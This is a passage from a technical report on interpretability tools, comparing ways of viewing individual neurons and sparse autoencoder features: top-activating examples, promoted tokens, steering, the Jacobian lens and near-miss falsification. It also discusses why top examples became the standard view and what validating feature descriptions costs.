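In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of features had coherent output lists, mostly in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost zero in the early layers to more than half in the last. The model's input lists were often coherent in the early layers but almost never after the first third of the model. The percentages depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose, but changing the cutoffs barely affected the output pattern across layers. A browser that opened with promoted tokens would therefore show an incoherent list for most features in the middle of a model.

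Some features affect which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to, a role that neither a list of tokens nor top examples would reveal. Liu and Deng used the weights to predict which features do this. Switching off a feature that directs a token's attention typically changed that attention at least 43 times as much as switching off a comparable feature.

Weights can also give the wrong idea of how a unit behaves on real text. Gerstner and Schütze studied an "again" neuron in which the weights behind the two numbers that make up each activation are very similar. They expected the two numbers to usually have the same sign, but on real text the first was positive and the second negative in 67.7% of cases.

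Their browser, GLUScope, already starts each page with a table that shows how often each combination of signs occurs and how large the activations are, followed by examples for each combination. Before reading any passages, a reader of the "again" page can see that there are four cases to explain. Collecting the data for OLMo-7B from 20 million tokens took about five days on one GPU. Each page then takes less than a minute to make, but the site covers only a few selected neurons.

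### Pushing a neuron and asking the model who it is

An online library of neuron personas, published in October 2026, shows how a chat model answers "Who are you?" while one of its neurons is pushed up or down. Its creators tested each of the model's 442,368 MLP neurons in both directions. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model identified itself as someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off-topic. Visitors can search the replies or look up a neuron by its layer and number.

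These replies provide causal evidence. If the model calls itself a pirate only when a certain neuron is pushed, that neuron's output can change the answer at that strength. But the neuron may normally have nothing to do with pirates. It might respond to ships or old-fashioned spelling, or the push might have weakened whatever makes the model say it is an AI. The neuron might also never reach that value on real text. A normal reply isn't informative either, since a neuron that matters for arithmetic may have no effect on "Who are you?"

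*DPN-LE*, a study of neurons linked to personality, reports that existing methods of editing these neurons can change a model's personality but make it perform worse overall, because the same neurons are also involved in general knowledge.

Ma, Liang and colleagues saw a similar problem in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) when they pushed three Gemma 3 12B features that were much more active on reasoning than on other text. The model's score on GPQA, a difficult science test with four options per question, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature. Two of these scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the pushes probably disrupted the model's ability to answer at all. They also point out that pushing a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often, and so seem to reconsider, even if the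 feature plays no part in reconsidering.

The replies would be easier to interpret if the creators of such a library also pushed random directions by the same amount, kept each neuron within its natural range, and asked several questions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test included two of these precautions, comparing each feature with random ones and matching the strength of the pushes by how much they changed the model's predictions. With careful scoring, pushing can reveal things that other views miss. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found that scoring features by the effects of an intervention explained some features that existing methods could not.

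### Starting from the reader's prompt

Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer may not know which of its hundreds of thousands of units to look up. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a demonstration from July 2026, starts from a conversation instead. In its example, a user asks Alibaba's Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without writing any intermediate steps, and readers can look for the unwritten step, "spider", among the words the lens finds inside the model.

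This is the J-lens that Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons. An older method, the logit lens, takes the running total at an early layer and converts it into words as if it came from the last layer. *J-Lens*, a LessWrong post, explains that this assumes every layer represents things in the same way. The Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers, and researchers have to fit it separately to each model. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.)

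*Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis, found that running the lens while a model generates text adds almost no overhead if the lens checks for only a small set of words. But the lens shows only which concepts are present, and *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* cautions that it reveals little about how the model computes them. The lens also may not work on every model, since the attempt in *J-Lens* to replicate the results on GPT-2 failed.

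A browser could use attribution to find the units that contributed most to the model's answer to a prompt. Arora and colleagues did this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly when the researchers set all the other MLP neurons to their average values. Their method needs only one backward pass per prompt. A reader could look through 200 neurons, but would still need a page for each one showing what it responds to.

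### Text that could prove the label wrong

Gao and colleagues found a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation saying it fires on every use of "stop" still scored well. A passage about a bus stop would have shown that the explanation was too broad.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) searched for near misses of this kind, sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. They found that these were more effective at refuting explanations that were too broad. A browser could display a few of them beside the top examples to show readers where the feature stops firing.

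In their 2026 study of reasoning features, Ma and colleagues looked for near misses in both directions. They began with the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. When they inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination.

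The researchers then examined 248 features that had not responded to the inserted words. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to generate a hypothesis about what each feature detected and to write two kinds of text that tested whether the feature tracked reasoning. The first kind contained no reasoning but matched the suspected pattern, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the style of someone thinking aloud. It counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half the feature's maximum on the original reasoning samples. The second kind reworded real reasoning while keeping its meaning, and it counted as a counterexample if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

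They offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might prefer a word like "wait" to the reasoning around it. In their simplified model, an SAE with perfectly suited directions minimizes

‖h − Wz‖² + λ·Σ|zᵢ|

where h is the model's activity, the columns of W are perpendicular directions of length 1, and z contains the feature activations. The best solution moves each component of h towards zero by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than that. Suppose that λ is 1, the word "wait" contributes 3 in one direction, and the reasoning contributes 0.3 in each of 100 others. Both parts have a total length of 3, but the SAE keeps 2.5 of the word and none of the reasoning.

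The result for the 248 features is weaker evidence against feature labels than it sounds. A language model with up to ten rounds of attempts can probably find exceptions to most short labels, and an exception doesn't show how often the label fails on ordinary text. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity, which is a better guide to that. The label "reasoning" also came from comparing two collections of text rather than from top examples, so the study doesn't test the usual kind of label.

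Falsification also takes a lot of compute. It took about two hours on one GPU for up to 20 features, or roughly six minutes each. At that rate, the 32,768 features of a single SAE would take more than four months. A browser could instead run the search only when a reader asks for it.

### One unit seen five ways

The imaginary dog unit from earlier fired strongly on 500 of 5,000 dog snippets and weakly on recipes, court rulings and football results. Suppose the 500 are adverts for puppies, and the unit helps the model predict that a number comes next, such as a price, a quantity, a fine or a score.

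| First view | What the reader sees | Mistake it would catch | Mistake it could cause or miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 20 adverts for puppies | The idea that the unit is inactive or random | The label "dogs" |
| Promoted tokens | Digits | The idea that the unit is about the subject of the text | The unit's strong preference for adverts |
| A pushed reply | "I am 7 years old" | The idea that the unit has no effect on the output | The label "child persona" |
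| The Jacobian lens on a story about a lost dog | The word "dog", although the unit is silent | The idea that the model needs this unit to represent dogs | What the unit does elsewhere |
| Near misses | Silence on the lost dog, activity on an advert for a bicycle | The label "dogs", which is both too broad and too narrow | How common each failure is |

The promoted tokens are the best clue here because they show why recipes and football results activate the same unit. They would be much less helpful if the unit directed attention, or if it were in a middle layer where the promoted tokens had no clear pattern. The near misses test the label most directly, since the unit would not activate on about nine out of ten new dog snippets.

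### When to start with top examples

Top examples are still the best place to start for finding out what activates a unit. They did better than output tokens on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, and they can show patterns that no single word expresses, such as a feature's dependence on position in the text. They are especially useful for rare SAE features, because 20 passages may cover much of their recorded activity.

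Several of the alternatives also depend on top-activating examples. A near miss is defined by its resemblance to text that activates the feature, and Ma and colleagues gave Gemini strongly activating passages so that it could form a guess and then try to refute it. Liu and Deng could describe a feature without any text, but to check the description they switched the feature off on its top-activating prompt.

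The effect on the output is a better first view for someone who wants to steer a model. A page that has to serve both purposes could show a few top passages next to the promoted tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed only five passages per feature for their combined descriptions, and Neuronpedia's SAE dashboards already contain both kinds of data.

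## Did convenience or validation make top examples the standard view?

According to the convenience explanation, researchers kept showing top examples first because tools made them quick to see, and no test had shown that these examples were enough to establish what a unit responds to. One claim can be true without the other, since a practice can be both convenient and well tested.

Nobody recorded why the field made top examples the standard view, so the evidence is indirect. It would support the convenience explanation if people adopted lists of top examples before testing them, kept them after unfavourable tests, and copied the format from tool to tool. It would count against that explanation if designers changed their pages in response to tests, or if researchers who start from top examples usually go on to collect stronger evidence.

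### The price of a list and the price of a test

A list of top examples costs almost nothing to make. For Llama 3 8B, one GPU collected the top 32 snippets for all 458,752 neurons in about 12 hours, or less than a tenth of a second per neuron. If the GPU rents for $2 an hour, the lists for the whole model cost about $24.

Having people check whether a description holds across a dataset costs far more. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) put the price at about $600 for one description of one neuron in an image model. To measure how well the neuron's activation correlates with the presence of the described content across 50,000 images, people have to judge whether the description fits each image. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that a task of 15 images on Amazon Mechanical Turk costs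 $0.06, or $0.004 per image, so three opinions on each of 50,000 images cost $600. For a few thousand neurons, the total can reach about $1 million.

The researchers found two ways to reduce it. The first was to choose the images more cleverly. Most descriptions fit very few images. If one fits 50 of the 50,000, a random sample of 180 images will contain none of the 50 more than four times in five, and such a sample is useless for estimating the correlation. The correlation is an average of products,

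ρ = (1/N) · Σ āᵢ · c̄ᵢ

where āᵢ is the neuron's activation on image i, and c̄ᵢ records whether the description fits that image. Both are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Images with a large product affect the result most, so the ideal is to pick each image with a probability proportional to |āᵢ · c̄ᵢ|.

Because c̄ᵢ is unknown until the workers answer, the researchers estimated it with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They gave 80% of the weight to a draw based on these estimates and 20% to an ordinary random draw, so that every image had some chance of selection. They then corrected for the uneven odds by counting an image with 100 times its normal chance of selection a hundredth as much. This technique, called importance sampling, reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

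The second remedy dealt with mistakes. Workers gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time, and if a description fits one image in a thousand, nearly all the "yes" answers will then be errors. Taking a majority vote doesn't help enough. The researchers instead used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the description really fits:

P(fits | ratings) = π · L₁ / (π · L₁ + (1 − π) · L₀)

Here π is the probability, before anyone has rated the image, that the description fits it, and L₁ and L₀ are the probabilities of these ratings if the description does or doesn't fit. Suppose π is 5%. If two workers answer yes and one answers no, the probability rises to only 15%, although a majority vote would count the image as a match. If all three answer yes, it rises to 66%. SigLIP's estimate for an image can also serve as π. This method reduced the number of ratings needed per image by a factor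 of about 3.

Together, the remedies made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. The researchers tested 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions for $2,160, or $2.16 each, instead of an estimated $90,000 using random samples and majority votes. Labelling every image for 1,000 pairs would cost $600,000. The exact saving is uncertain, since the earlier version estimated it at 150-fold, with workers who made errors 13% of the time. Even at $2.16 each, checking one description for every neuron in Llama 3 8B would cost about $1 million, roughly 40,000 times as much as the lists.

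This gap supports the convenience explanation, though it compares two different jobs. The $24 pays for lists that nobody has read yet, and the $1 million pays for tests of finished descriptions. Tests also no longer need people. Choi and colleagues wrote and scored descriptions for less than five cents per neuron in 2024, and in *Beyond Top Activations* an evaluation by SigLIP alone had only about 15% more error than the human study. If cost held researchers back, testing should become routine now that it is cheap.

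### What the cheaper test found

The workers judged descriptions from five methods, for 100 neurons in each of two image models. Linear Explanations, the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations, did best, but its descriptions had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the neurons' activations. Two methods that use large language models and concentrate on strongly activating images did no better than simpler ones. The researchers put this down to uneven quality and to descriptions that were too specific because they ignored weaker activations.

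Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the five methods differ in other ways. Two of the researchers had developed Linear Explanations, although they had also worked on two of the methods it beat. The winning version also learns from SigLIP's guesses, and the study used the same guesses to choose images and interpret ratings, which may have given that version an advantage. In the earlier version of the study, it still came first when the researchers interpreted the ratings without SigLIP.

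The result may not carry over to SAE features. Oikarinen and colleagues suggested that the methods based on language models might do better on these features, because top inputs describe them better.

### Inherited code and data

Browsers have borrowed a great deal from one another. Neuronpedia started with data from OpenAI and Neuroscope, and sae_vis copied Anthropic's page. OpenAI encouraged people to reuse what it had made for Microscope. Gerstner and Schütze write that Neuroscope largely inspired GLUScope. They built it with the existing libraries TransformerLens, which gives access to a model's activations, and CircuitsVis, which can colour tokens by activation. With parts like these, a ranked and coloured list takes little work to build, while most other views need new code.

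Automated methods also started from top-activating examples, and in 2024 *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* described this as the general approach.

Developers who borrowed the format may still have questioned it. Gerstner and Schütze, for example, split the ranked list by sign because an unsplit list can hide a readable pattern.

They also sort research on neurons by whether it examines what makes a neuron fire, what effect it has, or how the two are related. They consider the first kind "possibly the most frequent" and the last kind rarer. This is an informed impression, as they did not count papers.

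Looking at top examples first because it is easy can be sensible, and it does harm mainly when researchers stop there. Someone who uses the free lists to pick 200 promising neurons could then test a description of each for $432 in total, at the prices in *Beyond Top Activations*.

### What papers offer as evidence

Nobody appears to have counted how many papers interpret a unit from its top examples alone. Reviews of the field give opinions but no figures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats top examples as the simplest way to form a hypothesis about a unit and says researchers commonly present such hypotheses as conclusions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) criticizes the field for having no accepted measures of a good explanation and says cherry-picked results do not show that anybody understands a neuron. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability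 for Neural Networks*, recorded which techniques and models researchers used and whether they shared their code, but chose not to assess the quality of the evidence.

The closest thing to a count of the evidence is a pilot study in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to classify 186 claims about the insides of neural networks from 50 papers. Observation, such as noting which inputs make a feature fire, was the basis for 36 claims, and the other 150 rested on interventions, such as switching off a component and measuring what changes.

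Four in five claims were therefore supported by more than observation, which counts against the idea that people in the field stop at what they first see. But the researchers picked papers to cover many methods, and 16 of the 50 were about finding circuits, where interventions are common. The proportions may be quite different among papers that describe individual units. The study also grouped top examples with other observational methods, such as training a classifier on a model's activations.

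Joshi and colleagues then compared the wording of each claim with what its method could establish. They used three levels: two things occur together, changing one changes the other, and a component produces a result that would have been different without it. They placed verbs such as "encodes" and "represents" at the highest level. They found that 53.5% of the claims could suggest more than the evidence supported, or 47% under a more lenient reading of common phrases. Of the 36 observational claims, whose methods could establish only the lowest level, 23 used wording from the highest. It is easy to make this jump after reading a page of top examples, by going from "this feature fires on text about X" to "the model represents X".

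The researchers warn against treating these figures as evidence that the findings are wrong, since many people use "encodes" loosely. The classifications are also rough. Seven language models agreed only moderately on them, and fact-checking covered only 43 of the 186 claims. About one in six of the claims checked needed a correction.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* lists how about 20 studies scored descriptions of units. In five, people judged whether a description fitted the inputs that activated the unit most strongly, which the paper calls perhaps the most common method. Three more, by OpenAI and Anthropic, used a mixture of top and random inputs. The list is meant to cover every kind of score, so we can't take eight in 20 as the field's overall share, but it does show that even validation has often relied on top examples.

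The same paper measured how much is lost this way, using neurons whose function was already known, such as neurons in the last layer of a classifier, where each one stands for a category. It paired the neurons with correct and incorrect descriptions and checked how reliably each kind of score ranked the correct pairs higher, on a scale where guessing gives about 0 and perfection is 1. Correlation over a whole dataset scored 0.88 on average, judging only the top inputs scored 0.67, and correlation over a mixture of top and random inputs scored 0.66. Top inputs are therefore quite informative about which description is right, but clearly less so than the full range of inputs.

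Surveys of explainable AI research suggest that weak validation is common well beyond neuron browsers. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" in their title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people. The true share is probably higher, because a paper can report a human study without using such a phrase there. An older review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), covered more than 300 papers and found that one in three relied only on anecdotal evidence and one in five included a user study. Most of this work doesn't study individual units, but it makes the convenience explanation less surprising.

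### Older than the browsers, and partly tested

Researchers were printing top-activating images in papers by 2011, so browsers can't have created the habit. Convenience could still explain it, because a row of nine photographs was an easy figure to make. But some early papers, such as Le and colleagues' study of a face neuron, used the images alongside measurements.

The order of events was different for images and text. For image models, showing top examples was well established before a test supported it. OpenAI launched Microscope before anyone had published a careful test of whether people could predict a channel's response from its top photographs. Borowski and colleagues ran one later that year and found that people predicted better from the photographs than from the optimized images that Microscope seems to have put first.

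For text, Bolukbasi and colleagues published an unfavourable result about top-activating examples in BERT in 2021, a year before Neuroscope appeared. Neel Nanda, who built Neuroscope, warned readers about its lists of top examples, though the problem found in BERT may have been smaller there. Still, it is hard to argue that anyone chose to show top texts because a test had supported doing so.

Several later designers responded to criticism. Anthropic's 2023 viewer sampled the whole range of activations because its creators distrusted the top of the range. OpenAI released random samples with its GPT-2 data. Gerstner and Schütze describe the neuron viewer in OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, a set of tools from 2024, as showing texts from several ranges of activation, along with related neurons and the tokens most closely tied to a neuron's input and output weights. These designers clearly wanted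 more than what was quickest to display. But the order of the page changed less than its contents. Anthropic's 2024 paper still led with the strongest examples, and Neuronpedia led with labels written from them.

Another advantage of browsers is that critics can check a claim by following a link to the relevant page, which was one of OpenAI's aims for Microscope. This has worked at least once on a large scale, in Neuronpedia's explanation game. But a critic who opens the link sees the same list as the person who made the claim. Anyone could look up neuron 4e:55 from 2020 on, and if Cammarata is right about the V shape, the standard reading went uncorrected for six years. Catching that kind of mistake usually takes new inputs, which a fixed page can't provide.

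### Was there another way to show text?

Perhaps researchers used top examples for language models because nothing else worked as widely. Text optimized to activate a unit turned into gibberish. Lists of promoted tokens often make no sense in the middle layers, and an intervention needs a prompt and a behaviour to measure. Top examples are available for any unit that fires on the dataset, in any layer, and a visitor can read them without special training.

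Gerstner and Schütze mention another tool, LM Debugger, released in 2022, the same year as Neuroscope. It starts from one of the model's predictions, shows the neurons most active in it and what they promote, and lets the user change their activations. It covers one prediction at a time and has no page describing a neuron in general, so it could not have replaced Neuroscope. But it shows that people could already build an interactive tool around a neuron's effects.

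The lack of alternatives helps explain why browsers show real text, but it is a weaker explanation for why they show the top-ranked examples. A random sample of the texts on which a unit fires is just as general, and a program can collect it in the same pass over the dataset. The program keeps the first 20 such texts. When the n-th one arrives after that, it replaces a randomly chosen text in the sample with probability 20/n. This takes about as much computing as keeping the top 20.

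Two other reasons could explain why browsers showed top examples. The first is scientific, since strong activations usually have more influence on what the model does, as Tigges and colleagues later measured. The second is that top examples are much easier to interpret. Anthropic's annotator in 2023 usually couldn't form a hypothesis about a neuron from its whole range of activations, and many visitors would have had the same trouble with a browser that opened with random firings.
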